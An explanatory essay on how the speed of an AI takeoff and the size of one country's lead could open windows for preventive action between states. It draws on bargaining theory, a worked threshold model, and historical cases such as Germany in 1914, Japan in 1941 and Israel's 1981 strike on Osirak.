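# How AI takeoff speed and the size of a lead shape windows for preventive action

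## What takeoff speed, a lead and a window for preventive action are

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts in every field. Nobody knows how long it will last, or whether one country will go through it well ahead of the others. Both affect the risk of war, because a government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from advanced AI may prefer to stop the rival before it does. Strategists use the term "window" for the time in which such a move could still work. The window's length depends on how fast takeoff is and how large the leader's lead is.

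*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed proposal for deterrence between AI powers, says that the mere pursuit of an AI "superweapon" could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes", even if the weapon isn't feasible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that foreign governments might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they merely perceived its AI development as a severe enough threat.

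### Preventive action and preemption

Preventive action is what a state does, from coercion and sabotage to war, to stop a rival from becoming stronger when the rival is not about to attack. Preemption is striking first because a state believes its rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Israeli government wanted to keep it from getting any. The usual example of preemption is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, although scholars still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.

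Preemption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. In *Preventive War*, a survey of the concept, Rutgers political scientist Levy (2011) writes that leaders who preempt do not want war but feel they have no choice. Leaders who act preventively want a war in the short term because they fear having to fight later on worse terms. Levy sums up their reasoning as "better now than later". They are more concerned about the rival's growing power than about the current dispute.

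Levy uses the term preventive war only for military force, and lists covert action, rearmament and new alliances as other ways to forestall a decline. In the debate over AI, preventive action is broader and includes issuing an ultimatum, cutting off a rival's chips through export controls, sabotaging a training run with a cyberattack, and striking a data center.

### Takeoff and the automation of research

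The case for a fast takeoff rests on feedback. Once AI systems can do the AI development that people do now, each improvement helps produce the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, copied 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Progress is unlikely to be a million times faster, because experiments need chips, large training runs take months and some steps must wait for others. But even a tenfold speedup, they calculate, would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

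*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper on whether two countries could agree to pause AI development, models the bottlenecks by assuming that a laboratory must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace of research. Progress still accelerates in the model because total computing power doubles every six months and better AI makes each unit of it more productive. By the end of the takeoff, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast as at the start.

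In June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic warned that AI systems could be designing, training and improving their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

Authors disagree about where a takeoff begins and ends, which makes their figures hard to compare. Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, traces the classic definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, to superintelligence. She finds both terms vague. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, instead measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

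An early milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. Under the practical test in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI has reached this milestone when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Gan measures takeoff from that milestone to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. A takeoff measured from 20 percent automation will normally look longer than one measured from the Automated Coder, even if both describe the same events.

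### Speed and continuity

Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. Continuity is a separate property that describes whether capability rises smoothly or in sudden jumps. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, distinguishes the two in its textbook, but in ordinary talk people often use "gradual" to mean both "smooth" and "slow". This confusion matters when judging how much time a government would have.

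Gan's model makes the difference easy to see. At full speed its takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure that Gan borrows from an AI Futures Project scenario as an illustration and does not present as an estimate. Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 100 percent at the end. The model's equations give this path:

| Months since the start | Share of the takeoff completed |
|---|---|
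| 6 | 10% |
| 12 | 29% |
| 15 | 49% |
| 17 | 75% |
| 18 | 100% |

The curve has no jumps, but capability rises about as much in the last month as in the first eleven, and at the end it is rising some 28 times as fast as at the beginning. An observer extrapolating from the first six months would expect the whole takeoff to last five years. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, if a field leapt forward overnight after one discovery and then stood still for a decade.

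Progress that looks smooth inside a laboratory may also look abrupt from outside. In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, AI capability grows rapidly but without jumps, while physical technology such as batteries, robots and spacecraft hardly changes. Then AI far beyond human ability produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. In her slow takeoff, AI cannot speed up its own progress much until machines have also automated the physical side of the industry. In that case, outsiders would see factories and machines changing before AI had taken over all of science.

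The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, moderate takeoff as months or years, and fast takeoff as minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' summary in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic definition that many later writers adopted. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

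Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, would involve much faster growth than today's. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 percent. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again during 2035, the takeoff would count as slow, though the world economy would have quadrupled in five years. If growth stayed near 3 percent until output suddenly doubled in 2035, the takeoff would count as fast.

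AI Impacts looked for growth that abrupt in estimates of past output, allowing for the much longer doubling times of earlier ages. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not abrupt enough to qualify, so it was slow by Christiano's measure.

Economic output is an imperfect measure for a government worried about a rival's military power, because on Cotra's fast view very capable AI could exist before the economy had changed much. Labels for takeoff speed are also ambiguous. Bostrom would have called an 18-month takeoff moderate, and a writer in 2026 might call it fast. Giving the length in months, with the start and end points, avoids this ambiguity.

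### Leader, follower and lead

Suppose that country A reaches the Automated Coder milestone in January and country B reaches it in July. A is the leader, the state with the most advanced AI, and B is the follower, its closest rival. In July, A's lead is six months, because A reached B's current level of capability six months earlier. A lead in this sense is a length of time and does not by itself measure how much better A's systems are in July, which depends on what A did with the six months.

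A's lead over B can be shorter than the catch-up time, which is how long B would need to draw level if A stopped. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. This is because of diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to others through publication, imitation or theft. In this example, about 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from diffusion and the rest from its own research. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a scenario, so neither figure measures the gap between the United States and China today.

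The size of a lead can change. Patell and Guest note that advantages in AI development may compound, so a country with a small initial lead may end up with a much larger one. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the follower can copy the leader and how much the leader's better AI adds to the leader's research.

### Decisive advantage and the window

A lead worries rivals most if it could turn into what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom's "it" was an AI system, but some essays, including *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, apply the definition to a state. That essay observes that advocates of racing ahead seldom use the term, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" instead.

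Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on the rivals of the day. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, including safety from any counterattack. For states, a workable definition is an advantage large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals if it chose to. Patell and Guest's stricter definition also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide such an advantage against a nuclear power, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level.

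Cotra thinks how much a lead matters depends on takeoff speed. If a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, she thinks the leading country would probably gain a decisive advantage. But six months would matter very little if automating science only kept economic growth at its usual pace.

For country B, the time before A gains such an advantage is a window of opportunity, meaning a period when a state can use force or pressure to gain something it could not gain later. Once A is far enough ahead, B enters a window of vulnerability, when A can threaten it in ways it could not before. A may also see a window of opportunity, because a leader that expects B to catch up has reason to use its superiority while it lasts.

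A government can use a window only if it can tell when to act, so its leaders look for a threshold and a trigger. A threshold is a level of capability after which they expect the balance of power to change sharply. A trigger is a visible event that they can treat as the moment to act. Levy's clearest example of a threshold is the acquisition of nuclear weapons, for which a reactor nearing completion can serve as the trigger. There is no agreed threshold or trigger for AI.

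### Three claims about timing

The best-known claim about these windows is that a fast takeoff creates pressure to act now or never. Levy's work on preventive war provides a general basis for this claim. A rapid shift in power leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival, and losing those options makes a military response more likely. Leaders who are unsure how far the rival will rise may also judge this by how fast it is rising.

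A similar claim is that a narrow lead increases the pressure to act. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his influential essay series, that every month of lead will matter for safety and that the greatest risks come with a tight race. The argument can be extended to preventive action. If two countries are only months apart, sabotage that delays one of them by a few months could decide which arrives first, whereas a leader with a margin of several years would still be ahead after the same delay.

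The remaining claim is that gradual progress removes any clear moment to act. Levy holds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross an important military threshold. If AI improves a little every week, no single week stands out, and a government can always wait one more. The claim can apply to a fast takeoff as well as a slow one because it depends on how continuous progress is, not how long it takes. On Gan's smooth 18-month path, a follower's leaders would be under pressure to act quickly but would have no obvious day to do so.

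## Why a shift in power can make acting now look better than waiting

War harms both sides, so a declining state and a rising one should usually be able to find terms that each prefers to fighting. Expecting to grow weaker is therefore not enough reason for a state to fight. Window theory describes which shifts in power tempt a declining state to use force anyway. Bargaining theory explains why the rising state can't always prevent this with concessions, and gives a rough measure of how fast a shift must be before war looks better than waiting.

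### Van Evera's windows

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera wrote in *Causes of War* (1999) that war is "more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply." Such a shift opens what he calls a window, a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. He distinguishes windows of opportunity from windows of vulnerability, but a state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once.

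Van Evera also sorts windows by length and by cause. Germany had a long window and a short one in 1914. Russia planned a military buildup that would run until 1917, so German leaders thought they had about three years before the balance turned against them. Germany could also mobilize a month faster than Russia, an advantage that would last only weeks once mobilization began. Both windows were internal, meaning they came from changes inside the states. External windows come from diplomacy, as in 1956, when Israel attacked Egypt partly because it had a brief chance to fight alongside Britain and France.

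The most direct response to a window is to start a war, but a declining state may also take more risks in a dispute, because an unwanted war seems less disastrous than it would if time were on its side. It hurries negotiations and puts less value on agreements that the other side may break after growing stronger. The rising state, by contrast, wants to avoid war until the shift is complete. Van Evera does not think this restraint fully offsets the danger, because haste and distrust can wreck a settlement that both governments would have accepted.

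Prevention differs from preemption in that only the declining state has a reason to strike. In preemption, striking first brings an advantage, so both sides have a reason to strike, and better warning of an attack can calm them. Better warning doesn't remove the motive for prevention, because the declining state will still be weaker next year.

A given shift in power matters more when conquest is easier. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives the example of two states whose ratio of forces swings from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to win, the swing changes little. If 1.5:1 is enough, the swing reverses which state can conquer the other.

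In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera says that large windows are rare but that governments often imagine them. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably stemmed from real or imagined windows. A government acts on what it believes about the balance of power, so an imagined window can be as dangerous as a real one. But the remedies differ, because accurate information could close an imagined window and would only confirm a real one.

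### Levy's preventive motive

Levy first analyzed the declining state's reasoning in a 1987 article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. He prefers to treat prevention as a motive or strategy rather than as a type of war. Wars have several causes, and Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone caused one.

A declining state fears having to fight a later war on worse terms, and it also expects to lose bargaining leverage and face growing demands. Levy considers the size of the shift and whether it will last, as well as its speed. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and he regards this expectation as the critical reason they chose appeasement. The motive to act now is stronger in a world with two dominant powers, where few allies are strong enough to make a difference and a state weakened by war has less to fear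 from third parties.

The state must weigh all this against the risks of fighting now. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". The gain from a limited strike may also be too brief to justify the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years.

These considerations show what strengthens or weakens the motive, but not how fast power must shift to outweigh the harm of a war. A rising state that fears attack also has strong reason to offer concessions, and it is not obvious why a generous enough offer would ever fail.

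### Why the rising state cannot always buy peace

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a rising state can promise to remain generous after it has grown strong, but no court or police force stands above states to enforce the promise. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms, and the other state will have to accept them because fighting will be even less attractive than it is now. Both governments can foresee this, so the promise is worth little when it is made, even if the leaders who make it are sincere. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

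In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and it need not expect an attack. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

Fearon's other example is the approach to war in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany that it would not press its growing advantage in the Balkans. He writes that such a deal would be "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In his account, this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war alone.

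The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsher terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. But it can't, because when the time comes it will prefer to accept those terms.

The rising state's one way out is to give up some of its growth in power. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, by which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. This works only if the sources of power can be transferred or limited in a way the other side can rely on.

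Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism covers more than preventive war. It also applies when striking first brings a large advantage, since a state that holds back lets that advantage pass to its rival, and when the disputed territory is itself a source of military strength. More generally, Powell found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

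The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and says that commitment problems in particular increase the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A state leading in AI might sincerely promise to share the benefits or leave its rivals alone, but the more power it expected to gain, the less its rivals could do to enforce the promise.

### How fast the shift has to be

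Fearon's model turns the argument into a numerical condition. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a territory. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit forever. The rising state's chance of winning is q₁ in the first period and a higher q₂ in every later period. The discount factor d is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, and c is the cost of a war to the declining state.

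If the declining state fights at once, it can expect (1 − q₁)/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most it can receive in the first period is the whole benefit, worth 1. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The declining state's position is then worth exactly what it would get by fighting at the new, worse odds, which is (1 − q₂)/(1 − d) − c, discounted by d because it comes a period later. Fighting at once is better when

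dq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − d)²

A version for power that shifts continuously makes the role of speed clearer. It is a derivation from Fearon's condition and does not appear in the article. The whole stake, meaning all present and future benefits together, is worth 1/(1 − d). If C is the cost of war as a share of that stake, then c(1 − d) equals C and the right-hand side becomes C(1 − d). Now let each period be a short time h, measured in years. With a discount rate of r a year, d is about 1 − rh. If the rising state's chance of winning, q, grows by g a year, then q₂ is about q + gh. Substituting these, dropping the terms in h² and dividing by h gives

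g > r(q + C)

The left side is what the declining state loses from a year's delay, as its chance of winning falls. The right side is the most that the rising state can offer in return for the delay. If the rising state concedes everything for a year, it gives the declining state r of the whole stake. But the declining state could have had 1 − q − C of the stake by fighting, and it loses r(1 − q − C) by putting that off for a year. Its net gain from the concession is therefore r(q + C).

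Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent a year, the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, and war would cost the declining state half the stake. The threshold is 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.5), or 4.5 percentage points a year. (Fearon's original formula, with one-year periods, gives 4.7.) If the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 40 to 70 percent over ten years, it gains 3 points a year and peace holds. If the same climb takes one year, it gains 30 points a year and the declining state does better by fighting.

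The reason is easiest to see in what the rising state would have to concede at the outset to keep the peace:

| Time taken by a 30-point shift | Points gained per year | Share of current benefits needed to prevent war |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.5 | 40% |
| 10 years | 3 | 70% |
| 6 years 8 months | 4.5 | 100% |
| 3 years | 10 | 210% |
| 1 year | 30 | 610% |

If power shifts by more than 4.5 points a year, the rising state would have to hand over more than there is to give. It could make up the difference only with promises about the future, which the other side has no reason to believe.

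A discount rate of 2 percent would lower the threshold to 1.8 points a year, so even the ten-year shift would lead to war. Patience makes preventive war more likely in this model because a patient state gives more weight to the poor terms it will face later.

Ordinary economic growth seldom shifts power nearly that fast. Suppose, crudely, that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output. If a rising state had 40 percent of that output and grew three percentage points a year faster than its rival, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.7 points a year. To gain 4.5 points a year, it would have to outgrow the rival by about 20 points a year. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls economic shifts large and rapid enough to produce preventive war exceedingly rare.

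A decision to arm can change the balance of power much faster than economic growth usually does. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. Japan and West Germany were catching up with the United States economically, but neither built a powerful military, and the United States did not treat them as threats. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to acquire nuclear weapons would have transformed its position. An AI takeoff could make economic growth shift the balance quickly too. If a rising state's output doubled in a year while its rival's did not grow, its share of their combined output would rise from 40 to 57 percent, nearly four times the speed in the threshold.

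### When no speed is enough

However fast power shifts, the declining state will not fight if war is costly enough. By fighting now, it can expect 1 − q − C of the whole stake. If C is greater than 1 − q, this is negative, and the state would do better to concede everything. With q at 40 percent, the cutoff is a war that costs 60 percent of the stake. Beyond that point, the speed condition no longer applies, because the rising state can demand everything and its rival will still not fight.

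The limit also applies during the ten-year shift. After three years and four months, the rising state's chance of winning reaches 50 percent, and a war costing half the stake is then worth nothing to its rival. Until then the rival can threaten to fight, and the benefits of those years amount to about 15 percent of the stake. That is more than the 10 percent the rival could expect from fighting at the start, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent a war. In the one-year shift the threat lasts only four months, and the benefits of those months are worth less than 2 percent of the stake, far too little to make up for the 10 percent the rival could expect from fighting at the start.

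Raising the cost of war has little effect on the threshold until the cost reaches the cutoff. In the example, raising C from zero to 60 percent moves the threshold from 2 to 5 points a year. Above 60 percent, no shift, however fast, makes war worthwhile. Between two states with secure nuclear arsenals, the cost of all-out war is probably far above the cutoff, which fits Van Evera's view that nuclear weapons discourage war between states that can be deterred.

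A state would lose much less by using sabotage or economic pressure than by going to war, and might still consider them after ruling out war. The formula does not apply directly to these measures, because they delay a rival without deciding who gets the stake. They can also lead to a war that neither side would have chosen.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The 4.5-point threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the rising state makes all the demands and so keeps everything the two sides avoid losing by not fighting. The declining state bears the losses of war either way, in battle now or through worse terms later, so they hardly deter it from fighting. Taken literally, the condition implies war over a jump of a tenth of a point in a single week, which is hard to believe.

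Powell lets the declining state make the offers instead, so it keeps the savings from peace and waiting becomes more attractive. In his version, a 30-point jump leads patient states to war only if the fighting would destroy less than about 23 percent of what they are fighting over. If it would destroy half, no jump is large enough to cause war. Actual negotiations presumably fall between these extremes. In both models a large and sudden shift is harder to bargain over, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 4.5 points.

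Van Evera wrote about sharp fluctuations in power, but *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) analyzed shifts that play out over many periods and found that slow, persistent ones can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Small changes that no one would fight over separately can add up.

Fearon also assumes that both governments know the balance of power and how it will change. He stresses that preventive war can happen even when they agree completely about both. If they disagree, a shift that would otherwise have passed peacefully may lead to war. A rising state that expects to gain 3 points a year might offer 70 percent of the benefits, which will not satisfy a rival that expects it to gain 30 points a year. The rising state can say that its rival's fear is exaggerated, but it would say the same if the fear were justified, and it may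 be hiding part of its buildup.

Uncertainty about whether power will shift can also keep a state from fighting. Suppose the 30-point jump might come at the end of the year or not at all. With the same numbers as before, fighting would look better than waiting only if the declining state put the chance of the jump above about 47 percent.

Treating each state as a single decision-maker leaves out the interests of the people in charge. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose to fight if winning would help it stay in power, even when the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. Leaders' time horizons can instead favor waiting. Levy notes that elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war they start but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which amounts to a high discount rate. He adds that people often take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make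 a gain, so leaders facing decline may gamble more readily than the model implies.

The type of government may matter too. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that authoritarian leaders of declining states have preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever started one. Levy considers this too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained.

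In the model, war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize theories of this kind for not explaining how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. If the loser can recover, the winner may face the same shift in power again. In the worked example, if the declining state gets nothing after its victory ends, the victory would have to last about 36 years for war to be better than conceding everything at the start.

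## Whether states act when a window opens: the historical record

In most of the wars that Van Evera surveyed, leaders on at least one side thought it better to fight now than later. That does not show that windows usually lead to war, because leaders may reason the same way in crises that end peacefully, which scholars study less. Leaders who want a war anyway also have reason to claim that time is running out.

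### Counting windows instead of wars

Van Evera tested window theory with case studies, checking whether events in each crisis unfolded as the theory predicts. He concluded that they did and that windows explain a good deal of history. He left out a more direct test, whether states that face larger windows fight more wars, because measuring windows around the world would have taken a massive effort. His cases therefore show how a window can lead to war but don't establish how often this happens.

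In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked how often states act when a window opens. American strategists had been warning for several years that Soviet missiles were opening a window of vulnerability for the United States, but no Soviet attack came. Lebow later compiled a data set of wars since 1648, and he reports in *The Past and Future of War* that rising, great and dominant powers rarely fought mainly for security or material gain, and far more often fought for standing. He found no support for theories that trace war to the balance of power or to one state overtaking another. But a state that fights for standing may still decide when to fight because it fears decline, and a list of wars can't show how many windows passed without a war.

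Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, avoided this last problem by choosing power shifts first and then looking at what followed. The sample is twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. In each pair, the weaker state's economic output changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger state's over roughly a decade. The declining state started a war in six cases and the rising state in four. The other two shifts passed peacefully: Britain's decline relative to the United States before 1914, and Russia's relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s.

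Lee's figure of war in ten out of twelve cases overstates the danger. Lee included only pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the other state as their main enemy in a region, so the two were already likely to fight. The ten cases also come from only four separate wars, with eight of them from the two world wars. Germany in 1914 is counted both as a rising state against France and Britain and as a declining one against Russia.

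Lee's main finding is that declining states tended to start a war when they had a plan to win it quickly. Five had a plan to outflank or break through the enemy's defenses, and all five started a war. Of the seven that could only wear the enemy down, one did. Lee argues that a plan for quick victory leads a state to expect few losses, and that the chance to use it disappears as the rival grows strong enough to cover its weak points. Such a plan also depends on surprise, so the declining state can't reveal it to win better terms. States already set on war may have worked harder to find such plans, but Lee doubts this, because states that could produce a good plan whenever they wanted one would seldom fight wars of attrition.

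### What the statistical studies found

Larger studies disagree about whether an expected decline makes war more likely. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, ran what was apparently the first general statistical test and found that the preventive motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. This would make sense if power shifts often and states usually tolerate it.

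Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, pointed out that such tests usually measure the power a rival already has, whereas a state acts preventively because of the power it expects the rival to have. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and, from that, its chance of winning a future war. As a state's forecast chance of winning rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. The result supports the theory, although the model's forecasts may differ from what governments believed at the time.

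The initial gap in power also affects whether states act. Schub's *Unfair Fights* found that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state is still much weaker than its rival. Schub argues that the initial balance affects both the losses expected from a war and the certainty of its outcome. Conflict was not particularly likely as the two states approached equality, which scholars have long considered the dangerous moment. This evidence suggests that a strong state is more likely to act early in a rival's rise than when the rival has almost caught up.

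### Germany in 1914

German leaders could follow Russia's military buildup, due to finish in 1917, because army laws, budgets and new railways are hard to hide. They also talked openly among themselves about a closing window. During the July crisis, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that Germany would never again have such a good chance, since France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor at the time, later recalled the military's claim that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!"

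If German leaders believed this, they expected a very fast shift. If they thought their chance of success would fall from 50 to 20 percent in two years, for example, the expected drop was 15 points a year, more than three times the 4.5-point threshold in the worked example based on Fearon's model.

Even so, in Van Evera's account, Bethmann Hollweg thought the window was too small to justify a general war but large enough to justify crushing Serbia at the risk of one. This fits Kim and Morrow's argument in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They argue that shifts in power lead to small wars, which become large ones when other powers join in.

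Russia's first steps toward mobilization then opened a much shorter window. On July 30 Moltke argued against waiting for the result of further talks, because if they failed Germany would enter the war in the worst possible conditions. Russian generals were more willing to mobilize early because they knew that Germany was thinking about a preventive war.

Historians still argue over whether the window was a reason for war or an excuse. Van Evera's *Origins of World War I, Part II*, a set of lecture notes, summarizes the view of the German historian Fritz Fischer and his followers that Germany wanted the war, or at least that its actions caused it. If German leaders wanted to expand in any case, their fear of Russia may explain only the timing of the war. The statements do not settle the matter, because Moltke was trying to persuade a hesitant government and Bethmann Hollweg was explaining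 a disastrous war after the fact. But Moltke made his case in private, where he had less need of a pretext.

Adolf Hitler's reasoning in 1939 is easier to judge. He told his generals that favorable circumstances would be gone in two or three years, though he had called for conquest in the east since the 1920s. The closing window affected when he attacked, but he would probably have wanted the same war without it.

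Germany had also passed up a better chance to attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan, was facing a revolution at home, and could have done little to help its ally France. Germany provoked a diplomatic crisis with France over Morocco that year but did not go to war. Anyone who explains 1914 by the window alone also has to explain why the larger one in 1905 did not lead to war.

### Japan in 1941

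Japan had less time. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan's oil reserves would last about two years at most, and less in a major war. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944.

Both trends were clear. The American Congress had voted publicly for the new ships in 1940, and the Japanese navy knew how much oil it had. In September 1941, Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, told other leaders that Japan had a chance of winning at present, but that "we are getting weaker." Van Evera found that such arguments dominated the case for war.

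The window does not explain why Japan and the United States were in conflict. Japan had been fighting to expand its empire in China for years. Van Evera's course notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, describe a belief in the Japanese military that hostile powers had encircled the country and could strangle it by blockade, as the Allies had done to Germany in the First World War. The military expected an empire to remove this danger. The American embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it made the danger look real and shortened the time in which Japanese leaders thought they could still fight.

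Japan's leaders did not need good odds to choose war. Lee's data do not show that Japan had marked military superiority over the United States, and according to Van Evera, the top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. They were comparing a risky war with a future in which they expected to have to give in. They also doubted that the United States would keep an agreement once Japan had grown weaker, the commitment problem Fearon describes.

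### The United States and China's bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the United States could see that China would soon test a nuclear weapon, and President John F. Kennedy took the prospect very seriously. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Kennedy's options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

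China's first nuclear test was an obvious threshold, and American satellites could photograph the preparations. In August 1964 intelligence analysts concluded that a site at Lop Nur in western China could be ready in about two months. They still thought a test was more likely after the end of the year, because they believed China was short of nuclear material. On September 15 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. China exploded its first device on October 16.

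The United States had a visible trigger, a deadline and far greater military power than China, but it held back. One reason was that officials did not expect the bomb to change much soon. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of power in Asia for a long time and did not justify action that risked serious political harm or high military risks. Fuhrmann also reports that officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. The deadline applied only to stopping the first test, and the United States would remain much stronger than China for years afterward.

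The United States also declined to attack the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's public records, attributes this chiefly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

### Israel's strike on Osirak and other nuclear cases

Israel made the opposite choice on June 7, 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq was not on the verge of building a bomb, but the reactor was the center of its program, so a single raid could cause a real delay. The Israeli government said the reactor would start up in July or September, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel therefore had a deadline for striking even though an Iraqi weapon was still years away.

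Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had not bombed Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs" and another Holocaust would have followed. The raid came three weeks before an election, and Begin's critics accused him of choosing the date to win votes. The reactor's schedule is a plausible reason for the timing, but it does not rule out an electoral motive.

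Strikes like this one are unusual. Fuhrmann finds that states have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, but only a handful of times outside a war already under way. Cases in which governments considered a strike and held back are at least as informative. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's program in 1969 and South Africa's in the 1970s. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi once approved a plan, but the government called it off at the last minute. The United States prepared to risk war with North Korea in 1994 and then reached an agreement with it. A historian without access to government records would have seen no sign of several of these windows.

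Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, reduced the problem of unseen windows by including strikes that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, from 1941 to 2000. They found that past violent conflict between two states makes an attack more likely, with a coefficient of 2.85 and a standard error of 1.01 in their statistical model. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same figures. The true coefficient could plausibly be between about 0.9 and 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

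The target's type of government also seems to matter. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also worked on a bomb. Israel never bombed Algeria's nuclear facilities, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the two countries not having fought a major war. Governments seem to consider what a particular rival might do with a weapon, as well as how close the rival is to having one.

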